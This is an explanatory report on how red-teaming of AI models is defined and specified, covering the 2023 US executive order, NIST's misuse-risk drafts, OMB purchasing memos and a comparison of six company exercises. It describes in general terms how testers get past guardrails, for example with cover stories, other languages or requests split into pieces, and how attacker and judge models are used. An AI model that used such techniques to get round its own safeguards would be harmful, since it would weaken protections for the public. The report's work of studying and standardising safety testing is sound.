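# How red-teaming methods for AI systems are specified and applied consistently

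## What red-teaming is and how a government text can specify it

Red-teaming is a structured effort to find flaws in a system by acting as an adversary or determined misuser would. In AI, it usually means that people or other AI models try to make a system produce something its developer wanted to prevent, such as abuse aimed at one ethnic group or working instructions for making a poison. Since 2023, governments have told AI developers and public agencies to red-team their systems or, more loosely, to assess the risks, often without specifying how.

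Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and automated methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* and found thirteen ways in which the instructions to testers differed. Some testers had thirty minutes, while others had two weeks. Some were told to surface any harmful behaviour, while others were given a single risk area such as cybersecurity. All of this is called red-teaming, so a rule that uses the term without further detail leaves open what testers will do.

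### From war games to AI models

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the red and blue team colours to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. By the 1960s, the US military was using "red team" for the people who modelled the Soviet side, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024).

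*The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a report by the Defense Science Board, an advisory committee to the Department of Defense, used the term "red team" broadly. It covered teams that play the enemy, devil's advocates who attack the organisation's own plans, and boards that offer independent judgment. Complaints about unspecified exercises predate AI red-teaming. Members of the report's task force said they had rarely received a clear statement of objective when they served on red teams, and they recommended that the department write and distribute a best-practice guide.

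Red-teaming of computers grew out of time-sharing in the 1960s, when several people used one machine at once and might read each other's files. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) describes how RAND, a research organisation that worked for the US military, tried to break into early time-sharing systems for the government. In 1972 an Air Force panel reported that "tiger teams", groups assigned to get past a system's security controls, had succeeded every time they tried. This was alarming, but buyers couldn't use the results to compare systems because every system had failed. Two years later, *Security Test and Evaluation Tools* (Hollingworth, Glaseman and Hopwood, 1974) called the available techniques "quite primitive".

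*Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) uses declassified documents to reconstruct a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency red team played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces. Using off-the-shelf equipment, the team got far enough into Defense Department networks to seriously degrade military command and control.

According to Majumdar and colleagues, few AI researchers without a military or security background knew the term "red-teaming" when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Within a year, the DEF CON hacker conference had hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise yet. Majumdar and colleagues complain that the practice has narrowed from challenging plans early to mostly looking for flaws in finished models. But official definitions stayed broad, and the 2023 US executive order on AI defined red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities".

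### What red-teaming is not

Red-teaming is easy to confuse with several other activities, of which penetration testing is the most similar. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes voluntary technical guidance, defines both in its glossary of security terms. In *penetration testing*, assessors working under specific constraints try to defeat a system's security features. In a *red team exercise*, a simulated attacker targets the missions or business processes of a whole organisation, in real-world conditions. For example, a penetration tester might spend a week on the payroll software, while a red team that wants the payroll data might also phone the help desk and ask for a password. Most AI red-teaming is closer in scope to penetration testing, because testers usually examine one model in isolation from the system around it, as the Center for Security and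 Emerging Technology at Georgetown University points out (CSET, 2025).

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules that testers apply the same way to every system. A red-teamer reads the system's last answer and adjusts the next attempt, which helps uncover new problems but also means that two red-teamers rarely do the same thing. An audit checks an organisation against stated criteria. The 2024 survey by Feffer and colleagues cites older security writers who insisted that red-teaming "is not an audit". They argued that people who treat it as one may share less about possible weaknesses.

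Risk assessment is the larger job of identifying what could go wrong, estimating how likely and how bad it would be, and judging whether the risk is acceptable. Red-teaming provides examples of failures but much less evidence of how likely they are, because testers are trying to cause failures and most ordinary users are not. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes red-teaming by outsiders as one tool for risk assessment, alongside benchmarks and third-party assessments.

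Elicitation means trying to draw out the most a model can do before concluding that it cannot do something. CSET reports that people often use "elicitation" and "red-teaming" interchangeably. The difference matters once a model has guardrails, meaning the training, filters and rules that should stop it from producing harmful output. Attacking the guardrails tests how well they hold, while elicitation shows what the model could do without them.

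### One exercise from start to finish

The first step in a red-teaming exercise is to choose which version of the system to test. A developer can provide an early model with no guardrails, a nearly finished one, or the product the public already uses, and Ahmad and colleagues list a drawback for each. Testing the early model reveals the underlying risk, but that model is awkward to use and may not show everything the finished one can do. Testing the released product covers every safeguard, including account monitoring, but it produces findings only after the public has started using the product.

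The threat model comes next. It describes who might attack or misuse the system, with what resources and for what purpose. OpenAI frames this as "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" The answer should determine who is on the team. In six exercises, most of them run by private companies, Feffer and colleagues found teams of hand-picked experts, crowds recruited online or at an event, and language models prompted or trained to attack. Time and access tended to vary with the type of team. Experts usually had no fixed time limit and sometimes had a model without guardrails. Crowdworkers had limited time and ordinary access, and some kept returning to whatever harm was easiest to produce, so harder ones may have gone untested.

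After getting instructions, a human tester asks for something forbidden, reads the refusal, and tries again with a cover story, another language or a request split into harmless-looking pieces. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes the usual automated version, in which an attack model writes prompts, the target model answers them, and a judge model decides whether each answer counts as a failure.

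Human exercises also need someone to judge the results, which is difficult. OpenAI typically has its red-teamers record the prompt and the reply, the category of the finding, a risk level and notes on how they chose it. Ahmad and colleagues explain that staff then have to work out whether any existing policy forbids the output. If none does, they must decide whether to write one or to change how they want the model to behave.

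The final steps are to report the findings and fix the problems. When red-teamers found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can speak, sometimes imitated the user's voice in its answers, the company built a safeguard against this and an automated test for it. Public disclosure varies a good deal. Feffer and colleagues found no standard for it, and the organisers had published specific examples of harmful behaviour from only half of the six exercises.

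### Five levels of specification

A government can make each of those choices itself or leave it to the tester. A text's level of specification is how far it goes in settling them. The sample sentences below are illustrations and don't come from any actual law.

| Level | Sample rule text | What the tester still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Name | The developer shall red-team the model before release. | Everything, including what counts as red-teaming |
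| Definition | Red-teaming means a structured effort to find flaws in a model by acting as an adversary would. | Version, threat model, team, access, time, judging |
| Procedure | Five outside biologists shall test the model with and without guardrails for six weeks and log every attempt. | Which attacks to try and what counts as a failure |
| Measure | The developer shall report the share of 500 listed requests for which testers got a usable answer within ten attempts. | Who judges "usable", and how low a share is low enough |
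| Pass mark | The developer shall not release the model if that share exceeds 2 per cent. | How to bring the share down |

A drafter can specify the levels in any order. For example, a text could set a pass mark that fewer than 2 per cent of attacks may succeed without specifying a procedure, but a firm could then pass by hiring weak attackers. A measure has a similar gap if the text doesn't say who judges the results.

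Some existing rules name red-teaming without specifying what it must involve. SPARTA's *CA-8(2)* page, part of a catalogue of threats to space systems, reprints a US security control that calls for organisations to use red-team exercises that simulate adversaries. The control leaves a blank for each organisation to define its own exercises. That is defensible in a control written for many kinds of organisation, but readers can't tell from the control which exercises any particular organisation ran.

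Any level in the table can be combined with any way of checking that the tester followed the method. The developer might certify itself, an outside auditor might read the logs, or a government laboratory might run the tests again. Under a name-only rule, though, the checker can check little beyond whether some event took place. A strict pass mark that a firm certifies for itself may deserve less trust than a loose rule under which outsiders do the testing.

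### Three senses of consistency

"Consistent" needs splitting up as well, because an exercise can be consistent in one sense and fail in another.

In the most modest sense, consistency means that the same team gets the same result when it repeats its exercise. Even this isn't guaranteed, because a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently on different tries, developers update their models, and human testers learn as they go. CSET advises readers to treat a red-team result as a "snapshot" under specific conditions.

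Reproducibility further requires that another team following the same description gets the same result. This depends on how complete the description is. Feffer and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when only the instructions change. They took five sets of real instructions, rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, and had one attack model act on all 45 versions against five target models, using the same attack algorithm and the same judge throughout. On one well-guarded model, GLM-5.2, 13.9 per cent of attacks succeeded when the instructions named only "physical harm", and 5.1 per cent when they narrowed this to loss of life. Across all five models, by contrast, attacks involving psychological harm succeeded most often when the instructions were most specific, so there is no simple way to correct for wording that a tester has not disclosed. The attacker was an AI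 model, and the effect on human teams could be larger or smaller.

Comparability means that results for two systems, or from two teams, measure the same thing, so that a reader can rank them. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for comparing attack success rates, the share of attacks that get the forbidden behaviour. The two rates must stand for quantities that can meaningfully be compared, and each must be a valid measurement of its quantity. Their medical analogy is a trial that compares three-year survival on the old treatment with two-year survival on the new one. Counting the survivors more carefully would not make that comparison valid. They also imagine a definition of bad behaviour that counts any answer containing the word "hibiscus" as a failure. Two teams using that definition could reproduce each other's scores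 exactly and learn nothing about safety.

### One rule, two firms

Suppose the rule is "red-team the model before release". Firm A could comply by giving ten of its staff two days with the chatbot in the form the public will use, and Firm B could comply by giving a group of outside biologists six weeks with a version of its model that has no guardrails.

Firm A's staff spend about 160 working hours in total on testing. They can find that the chatbot insults people, repeats private data or can be manipulated with well-known tricks, and they can find faults in both the model and the filters around it. They can establish very little about biological weapons. If they ask about pathogens and report no problem, two days of testing by non-specialists cannot show whether the model lacks dangerous knowledge, the guardrails blocked it, the staff asked badly, or the chatbot gave a dangerous answer that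 none of them could recognise.

Firm B's biologists are much better placed. They can tell a working laboratory protocol from one that only sounds plausible, they have time to follow up a half-useful answer, and they test the model without guardrails. But they can't learn whether the guardrails would have stopped a member of the public, and they learn nothing about fraud, self-harm or racial bias, which nobody asked them to examine. Even if they find no danger in biology, the final model may still be dangerous. If Firm B removed the guardrails by supplying an early snapshot, that snapshot may have lacked later training that makes the model more capable, a drawback that Ahmad and colleagues list for this kind of access.

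Firm A's report lists three minor faults, and Firm B's lists forty answers that worried a biologist. These results are not comparable, because Firm A tested against a curious or mischievous customer and Firm B against a skilled, patient poisoner who had already got past the guardrails. A reader in a hurry would take Firm A's model for the safer one, but Firm B's could easily be safer. Each firm might well get its own result again, and another team of biologists might reproduce Firm B's findings if it published its instructions, but that would not make the two results comparable.

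CSET suggests that exercises on guardrails should perhaps always include an unguarded version for comparison. If the same biologists had spent the same time on both versions of both models, the difference between versions would have shown what each firm's guardrails contribute, and the unguarded results would have allowed a fairer comparison of the underlying models. Neither model would have been proven safe, because red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but not that none does. Adding a definition to the rule would have changed nothing, because both exercises already fit that definition. The drafter would have had to specify at least the model version, the threat model, the testers' expertise and the time they were given.

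## The 2023 US executive order and the guidance it asked for

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order covers subjects from workers' rights to biological weapons, and its opening principles call for "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations" of AI systems. It also defines red-teaming and bases two duties on it. Whether those duties could produce repeatable and standardised results depended on how precise the definition was and on guidance that NIST had yet to write.

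### The definition, phrase by phrase

The definition begins with "a structured testing effort". "Testing" rules out argument alone, so a devil's advocate who attacks a launch plan in a meeting is not red-teaming under this definition, although the Defense Science Board would have counted that in 2003. "Structured" presumably rules out someone idly trying to make a chatbot swear. The order doesn't specify how much structure is enough, but a one-page plan for a two-hour session would probably do.

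Under the executive order, the purpose of red-teaming is "to find flaws and vulnerabilities". A team that finds twelve flaws has therefore achieved that purpose, even if it doesn't know how often they occur or how many remain.

The order defines red-teaming as a search for flaws "in an AI system", and an AI system as anything that "operates in whole or in part using AI". A model is only a component of such a system, so red-teaming in this sense also covers the filters and the application around the model. But the reporting duty in section 4.2 concerns how a *model* performs in red-team tests, so a company could reasonably have tested either the model alone or the whole system.

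The next phrase in the definition, "often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers of AI", describes common practice. The word "often" means that it is not a condition, so an outsider who attacks a live product without telling the developer also meets the definition.

The definition mentions adversarial methods only in its second sentence, where red-teaming is "most often performed by dedicated 'red teams' that adopt adversarial methods". Read literally, "most often" applies to the methods too, so they are usual but not required. A company could then run a benchmark, such as a fixed list of 500 questions, on its model and call it red-teaming because it is a structured effort to find flaws. A lawyer could defend that reading, though most security specialists would object to it.

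The definition ends with examples of what a team might find: harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen or undesirable behaviour, limitations, and risks from misuse. The list is open-ended, and nobody has the job of deciding what is harmful or undesirable. Bad arithmetic is a limitation, so a company could report only arithmetic mistakes and never ask the system about pathogens.

The definition does not specify the threat model, the testers' expertise, their time and access, or what they should write down. It also does not require that anyone be able to repeat the exercise, although the same list of definitions later describes a "testbed" as a facility for "rigorous, transparent, and replicable testing".

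### Two duties and a gap of six months

A loose definition matters less if a detailed procedure follows, and Biden asked for one. Section 4.1 of the order gave NIST 270 days to establish guidelines, "including appropriate procedures and processes", to enable developers to conduct red-teaming tests. AI in national security systems was exempt.

The guidelines were especially for developers of *dual-use foundation models*. These are large general-purpose models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. One of the order's examples is helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. A model counted as dual-use even if its guardrails blocked such requests. This suggests that the drafters cared about what the model could do without guardrails, but they didn't require developers to give red-teamers a version without them.

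Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring companies developing or intending to develop these models to send the government information about their training plans, security and red-team results. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data.

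Companies were to report results from red-team testing "based on guidance developed by NIST". But the reporting requirement was due in late January 2024 and the guidance only in late July. The drafters covered the gap with an interim rule. Until the guidance existed, companies had to report the results of any red-team testing they had conducted on four subjects:

- making it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
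- discovering software vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them
- using software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- the possibility that a model could replicate itself or spread

This requirement set the subjects but let each company choose its method. It obliged companies to report tests but not to run them, so a company that had never tested for self-replication had no results to send. Two companies could comply with tests as different as those of Firm A and Firm B, and an official who read both reports could not have ranked the models. Section 4.2 didn't require anyone to publish the reports, so the public can't see how much they varied.

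### The Carnegie Mellon workshop

In February 2024, before the guidance was written, Carnegie Mellon University brought together people from universities, companies and government for a day to discuss what it should contain. *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024) is the university's white paper from the event. Elham Tabassi, the chief technology officer of the new US AI Safety Institute inside NIST, said that NIST develops guidance by holding listening sessions, distilling the comments, developing measurement standards and then helping people apply them. A consortium of more than 200 organisations was going to help with the red-teaming guidelines.

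Hoda Heidari, a Carnegie Mellon professor who works on ethics and computing, said many people welcomed that a landmark policy document mentioned a specific risk assessment method. But she argued that significant questions remained about what a red-teaming exercise "precisely entails", how to conduct one effectively, and what role it can play in regulation. She drew on her group's comparison of six company exercises and proposed criteria that a guideline should cover. She also warned against letting red-teaming replace wider risk management.

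The panels that followed supported her point. Researchers on the first panel asked whether red-teaming should be adversarial or just look for flaws. The words "most often" in the order create the same ambiguity. On the industry panel, which included people from Microsoft Research and Hugging Face, one speaker wanted legislation to define and standardise red-teaming. The policy panel, with speakers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, asked for "crisp definitions" so that testers could measure a system against clear objectives.

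The white paper's first conclusion is that effective red-teaming needs "a functional definition" covering its components, scope and limitations. The order's definition was about four months old by then, but these specialists evidently didn't think it was adequate. Several of the speakers worked at companies that red-team models, yet they were still asking what the word meant. It is hard to tell how widely each view was held, because the discussion lasted one day and the white paper attributes few remarks to individuals.

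### What NIST delivered

NIST published a draft on 26 July 2024, 270 days after the order. In its public list of progress, NIST grouped the red-teaming duty with duties on benchmarks and test environments, and listed several items as responses to the whole group. These included the draft, a free software tool called Dioptra that measures how certain attacks degrade an AI system's performance, and a testing programme called ARIA. NIST AI 600-1, a guide to the risks of generative AI, responded to another part of the order.

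Of the guidance the order asked for, NIST's draft *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), also called NIST AI 800-1, is the closest to a red-teaming guideline. It is voluntary and recommends 21 practices, one of which concerns red-teaming a model's guardrails. It covers only deliberate misuse and leaves out bias, discrimination and false statements, although its glossary repeats the order's definition of red-teaming, which includes discriminatory outputs. Even a finished version would therefore have covered only part of what the order called red-teaming.

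For that part, though, the draft is far more specific than the order. Under the draft, before claiming that attackers are unlikely to misuse a model, a developer should check that an adequately resourced red team has tried to misuse it and failed. The developer sets the team's goal in advance, picks people capable of reaching it, and gives them an incentive to succeed. It then compares their expertise, time and resources with those of a real attacker. If the attacker would have more, the developer can make the team's task easier, for example by granting extra access or splitting the task into pieces. The developer should account for any remaining gap when interpreting the result.

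If Firm A from the earlier example followed the draft, it would have to recruit better testers or admit that its two-day exercise provided little evidence about biological weapons. The order's definition alone would not require it to do either.

In January 2025 NIST published a second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, after comments from more than 70 experts. The red-teaming advice changed in several places.

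| Choice | July 2024 draft | January 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | Outside experts who are meaningfully independent of the developer | People able to do the task, with independence as one factor to consider |
| How to judge success | A goal set in advance | A clearly defined task and a performance metric |
| What to test | Each level of access an attacker might have | The same, and also the model without guardrails, with them, and inside a finished product |
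| How long the result holds | The developer states a period | The developer considers what may become public about getting round the guardrails |
| What to record | Includes a summary of the strategies the team tried | Includes a high-level summary of results and the team's own feedback |

Asking for a metric is an improvement, and so is testing the same model with and without guardrails. But dropping the summary of strategies makes red-teaming harder to reproduce, because a second team can't repeat attacks that nobody has described. There may be a good reason to keep such a summary from the public, but the drafts already allow developers to share sensitive documentation only with selected parties.

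Both drafts also treat red-teaming differently from other tests. For capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, NIST asks for a description "in enough detail to reproduce it", but the documentation list for red-teaming has no equivalent. A long new appendix on measurement, with options for test environments and grading, is also for capability evaluations.

The January 2025 draft comes closest to a shared threat model in its appendix on chemical and biological risks. To help organisations assess risk more consistently, NIST offers three profiles of non-state attackers: an organised violent group with some funding, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. If two developers tested against the third profile, their results would at least concern the same kind of attacker. But NIST calls the profiles illustrative, and developers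 can choose others.

Neither draft sets a pass mark. In July 2024 NIST recommended that each developer define its own risk threshold for every threat profile. In January 2025 it instead advised developers to consider risk in the context of "organizational risk tolerances". Two teams following the later draft would still use different testers, metrics and thresholds, but they would record their goals, expertise, access and time, which a reader could use to work out why the results differed.

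### Red-teaming as a condition of purchase

The government can also ask for tests in its contracts when it buys AI, without regulating anyone. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, set rules for federal agencies that buy AI in *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), usually called M-24-18. According to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, the memo's additional practices for generative AI included evaluations, testing, red-teaming and sharing the results.

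HackerOne's *New Guidance for Federal AI Procurement Embraces Red Teaming* welcomed the memo for treating red-teaming as a critical element of federal purchasing. HackerOne sells red-teaming services, so it had a commercial reason to welcome this. NIST's guidance was still a draft, so an agency that wanted comparable red-team results from two vendors would have had to write a procedure into its own contracts.

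The memo had little time to change practice. Agencies had to bring contracts for AI that affects people's rights or safety into line by 1 December 2024. For other AI, the rules took effect only after Biden had left office. They applied to contracts from solicitations issued on or after 23 March 2025, 180 days after the memo, and to extensions of existing contracts from the same date.

### What the revocation ended

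President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, according to the US Code note reproduced by Counsel Stack. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179. Section 5 of that order (Federal Register, 2025) directed officials to review every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken under Executive Order 14110.

The revocation ended Biden's instructions to NIST to write red-teaming guidelines and to Commerce to collect red-team results from developers. It did not require anyone to withdraw the AI 800-1 draft, which NIST had released five days earlier. The draft was voluntary, and NIST had also tied it to an act of Congress, the National AI Initiative Act. NIST's announcement, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, last updated on 4 February 2025, still invited comments until 15 March. The order's definition of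 red-teaming remained in the draft's glossary.

M-24-18 lasted a little longer. Trump's order directed OMB to revise it, as the law firm Akin explains in *OMB Issues Memorandum on Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). The Advancing American AI Act requires OMB to provide for AI purchasing in some form, which may be why OMB replaced the memo instead of cancelling it. OMB issued the replacement, M-25-22, on 3 April 2025, eleven days after the old memo's general rules began to apply. In the White House (2025) announcement, Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed slow adoption of AI on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes."

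The scope section of OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) mentions red-teaming only in a footnote, which gives the development of general red-teaming methods as an example of work the memo does not govern. OMB had used the same footnote in 2024. Under the memo, agencies researching the market should seek demonstrations and tests "where practicable", in conditions close to those of actual use. A team of officials should help draw up an initial list of risks to evaluate.

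Testing under realistic conditions is useful to a buyer, but it differs from red-teaming. An agency could learn that a chatbot handles benefit claims well on the agency's network without learning what happens when a claimant tries to trick it. A companion memo covers AI that serves as a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people. Federal Budget IQ's *White House Shifts AI Policy Direction* lists testing before deployment and impact assessments among the memo's requirements. A red-team exercise could satisfy the testing requirement, but so could many other kinds of test.

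### What NIST has published since

NIST has kept working on how to evaluate AI models, mostly using methods other than red-teaming. In January 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the AI Safety Institute, released a draft, NIST AI 800-2. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, starts from the problem that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". The draft gives voluntary advice on choosing and running a benchmark and on analysing and reporting the results.

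Benchmarks are a sensible place to start if the aim is consistency. Two teams can get different scores on the same benchmark if they set up the model differently, and written practices can narrow that gap. Such practices could specify much less of a human red-teamer's work in advance. CAISI acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every evaluation objective and expects to write voluntary guidelines for other types of evaluation, but it has not committed to writing any on red-teaming.

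In NIST AI 800-3, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) took the statistics of benchmarks further by using generalised linear mixed models, statistical methods that can here estimate both how difficult each question is and how well each AI model performs. NIST illustrated the approach with results from 22 leading language models on three benchmarks, and reports that in many cases it measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. The approach would be hard to transfer to open-ended red-teaming, where red-teamers seldom ask different models the same questions. Unless many models have answered the same questions, it is much harder to tell whether a model failed because the question was difficult or because the model is weak.

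NIST followed with two more projects in the summer. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes AITE, a scheme in which NIST tests models on unseen data, starting with models that handle both images and text. In August, NIST (2026) opened another draft, NIST AI 200-2, for comment. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) explains that the draft has a four-stage method for organisations to design assessments around their own objectives. Two organisations that follow it faithfully should therefore end up with different tests.

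As of December 2026, there appears to be no finished federal guideline on red-teaming AI models. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), a web page last updated in January 2025, lists AI 800-1 only as a second public draft, and the 2026 publications described above cover benchmarks or evaluation in general. International guidance has not filled the gap either. NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document on evaluations in July but excluded red-team testing from its scope. The US government resumed testing advanced models under a June 2026 order but has not published its method.

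## Six company exercises compared, and the questions a guideline should answer

With no finished government guideline to follow, companies have decided for themselves what red-teaming involves. In a 2024 study, Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared six exercises on early language models. Companies have since replaced those models, but the study remains a useful record of how much early red-teaming exercises could differ. The group also used its findings to draw up a list of questions for future red teams.

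The exercises covered Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, Anthropic's Claude 1 and Claude 2, and the models that visitors attacked at the DEF CON conference. For each, the researchers asked what the organiser meant by red-teaming, which model and risks the exercise covered, who the testers were, what resources they had, and what happened to the findings. They also classified 104 research papers and analysed the comments NIST received after it asked the public in December 2023 how to carry out its part of the executive order.

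The researchers found the six exercises by searching for public reports and news stories, which is a weak way to sample. The study would miss a company that tested carefully but published nothing, and would make one that published little look careless. It is good evidence that practice varied widely, but it can't show how common any one practice was.

### How the exercises differed

| Exercise | Rounds | Testers | Time | Failures published |
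|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | Several | Experts | No fixed limit | No examples |
| GPT-4 | Several | Experts | Six to seven months | Selected examples |
| Gopher | One | Language models | Depended on computing power and number of prompts | Selected examples |
| Claude 1 | One | Crowdworkers | 30 to 50 minutes per task | All 38,961 attacks |
| Claude 2 | One | Experts | Six to seven months | No examples |
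| DEF CON | One | Conference visitors | One short task each | No examples |

The months in the table are elapsed time and the minutes are working time, so readers can't use them to calculate how much more effort the experts put in.

Goals varied as well. Anthropic aimed the Claude 2 exercise at national security risks, but broad targets, such as any "harmful" behaviour, were more common. Some of the early work Microsoft called red-teaming was closer to open-ended exploration of what the underlying model could do. Microsoft and OpenAI also used the results of early rounds to decide what to examine next. This is a sensible way to follow up a lead, but two teams starting from the same plan could be testing quite different things by the third round.

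The choice of testers also affected access to the models. Most human testers, including experts, used an ordinary interface. When a language model carries out the attacks, the organiser usually needs full access to the target's parameters (the numbers set during training), which most outsiders don't have. Feffer and colleagues point out that developers trained the judges for automated exercises on existing collections of offensive chat, which cover only certain kinds of offence, so other kinds of failure could go uncounted.

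### Why short sessions find easy harms

Time limits help explain why some crowdworkers kept returning to the easiest harms. The organisers gave broad instructions, hoping for variety, but the short sessions made variety less likely.

Suppose a tester has forty minutes. Getting the model to produce an insult takes five minutes, while getting working software for a phishing scam takes two hours, so the tester can finish with eight insults or with nothing. A tester who wants to do well, or is tired of refusals, will collect the insults. Recruiting a hundred testers on the same terms will produce 800 insults and no phishing software, because none of them has two hours.

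The number of attacks collected, such as the 38,961 on Claude 1, mostly reflects how many people took part and for how long, so a large number does not necessarily mean thorough coverage. Similarly, the category with the most successful attacks may only be the quickest to exploit, rather than the model's worst weakness. Feffer and colleagues note that none of the six organisers had tried the obvious remedy of giving a crowd more time and resources. They add that experts would still need to evaluate some of what such a crowd found.

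### What happened to the findings

Anthropic released all the attacks on Claude 1, while OpenAI and DeepMind published a selection from their exercises. The organisers of the other three exercises withheld specifics because the models were already in public use or the subject was national security. Those are reasonable grounds for withholding such details, but they don't explain why no organiser published the full cost of its exercise. Feffer and colleagues regard cost figures as fairly safe to release, and outsiders would need them to judge whether they could afford a similar test.

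Every exercise uncovered problems, but none led a company to withhold its model. The remedies ranged from techniques that developers could apply at once to ideas that were still theoretical. Often the researchers couldn't tell whether a developer had fixed the problems its testers found. They suggest that nobody stopped a release partly because a company's own staff have conflicting interests when they consider recommending against one, and outside testers usually have no power to enforce such a recommendation.

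Red-teaming is still useful. In all six cases it exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. The group objects to presenting such a loosely defined activity as an answer to every risk, which they call "security theater".

### What the research papers and public comments add

Academic work was no more uniform. Of the 104 papers, 42 combined human effort with AI tools, 28 attacked a particular part of a model or its training, 20 relied on people alone, and 14 used automated search to keep altering a prompt until it worked. Some researchers assumed an attacker who could only type prompts, and others assumed one who could corrupt the training data.

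The papers also concentrated on harms that are hard to judge consistently. Sixty-nine covered only risks whose definition or seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech. Only 19 dealt solely with harms the group considers undisputed, such as leaking private information. Judges who agree about leaked data might score the same insults very differently.

The comments to NIST show that companies with red-teaming experience wanted more guidance too. Google complained that people often used "red-teaming" as a "catch-all" for safety testing, and the Business Roundtable, which represents large US companies, asked for global standards. OpenAI and Mozilla wanted NIST to separate tests of a model from tests of the whole system around it. Meta suggested that NIST collect examples of good practice.

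They disagreed about the role of outsiders. Google wanted guidelines to be "flexible" and to call for external red-teaming only where it was necessary and technologically feasible. It also argued that companies need not publish many of the vulnerabilities they find. Intel preferred to begin with technical specialists and add experts in other subjects as needed. Mozilla pressed for independent testing, and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, wanted red-teamers who represent a system's expected users. Both camps supported a clearer definition, but it would not have settled this dispute or removed most of the differences between the six exercises. Those differences came from choices about people, time and disclosure.

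### The question bank

Feffer and colleagues turned the gaps they had found into a bank of questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise.

| Phase | Main questions | Inconsistency they address |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Which version of the model, and with what guardrails? What threat model and vulnerability? What level of risk is acceptable? What counts as success? Who is on the team, and why? | Two results that look alike but measure different things |
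| During | What time, computing power and access do testers have? What are their instructions? Which methods and automated tools may they use? | A second team that can't repeat the first team's work |
| After | What reports exist, and who sees them? What did the exercise cost? Did it meet its own criteria? Who will fix the problems, and how will anyone check the fix? | Findings that lead to a report or repair at one company and to nothing at another |

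The questions for the first phase mostly concern comparability. In the example of the two firms that complied with the same rule, an answer about the threat model would immediately show that Firm A had modelled a mischievous customer and Firm B a skilled poisoner. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) similarly recommends that developers say in more detail which attackers an evaluation models, to make comparisons between systems more meaningful. Setting the success criteria in advance also prevents the organiser from deciding afterwards that whatever the team found was acceptable.

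Later research supports the questions about what happens during the exercise. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the make-up of the team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools can significantly influence the outcome. Besides how specifically the instructions named a harm, Feffer and colleagues' 2026 follow-up looked at whether they included worked examples or explicit definitions of harm. Attacks succeeded 21.7 per cent of the time with worked examples and 14.4 per cent without them. With explicit definitions, the success rate was 15.1 per cent, compared with 18.7 per cent without them. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the examples or definitions, because the sets of instructions also differed in other ways.

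The last group of questions covers reporting and follow-up. If two companies both find that a model gives dangerous advice, their exercises are consistent, but the effect on the public will differ if only one company has named someone to fix the problem.

Organisers can answer all of these questions truthfully and still run incompatible tests. The question bank includes a question about time limits but does not recommend a limit. The bank would make differences between tests visible, but a regulator who wanted to remove them would have to turn the questions into requirements, such as a minimum of forty hours for each expert. Disclosure is the easier step, and Canada's innovation department (ISED) has recommended something like it for AI evaluations in general. *What information should AI evaluators share?* advises evaluators to state the purpose and context of a test and to document its metrics,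 datasets and protocols.

The bank had not been tested when it was published. The paper calls it the start of a conversation and leaves its evaluation, and any rubric for scoring the answers, to future work. A 2026 experiment by the same researchers examined only the effect of instructions, and it used AI attackers. It is still unknown whether two human teams would get more similar results if both filled in the whole bank.

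### Claude 2 and the missing answers

For example, the study answers some of the bank's questions for Claude 2. The exercise covered national security risks, the testers were experts in relevant subjects and had no fixed time limit, and Anthropic released the model afterwards.

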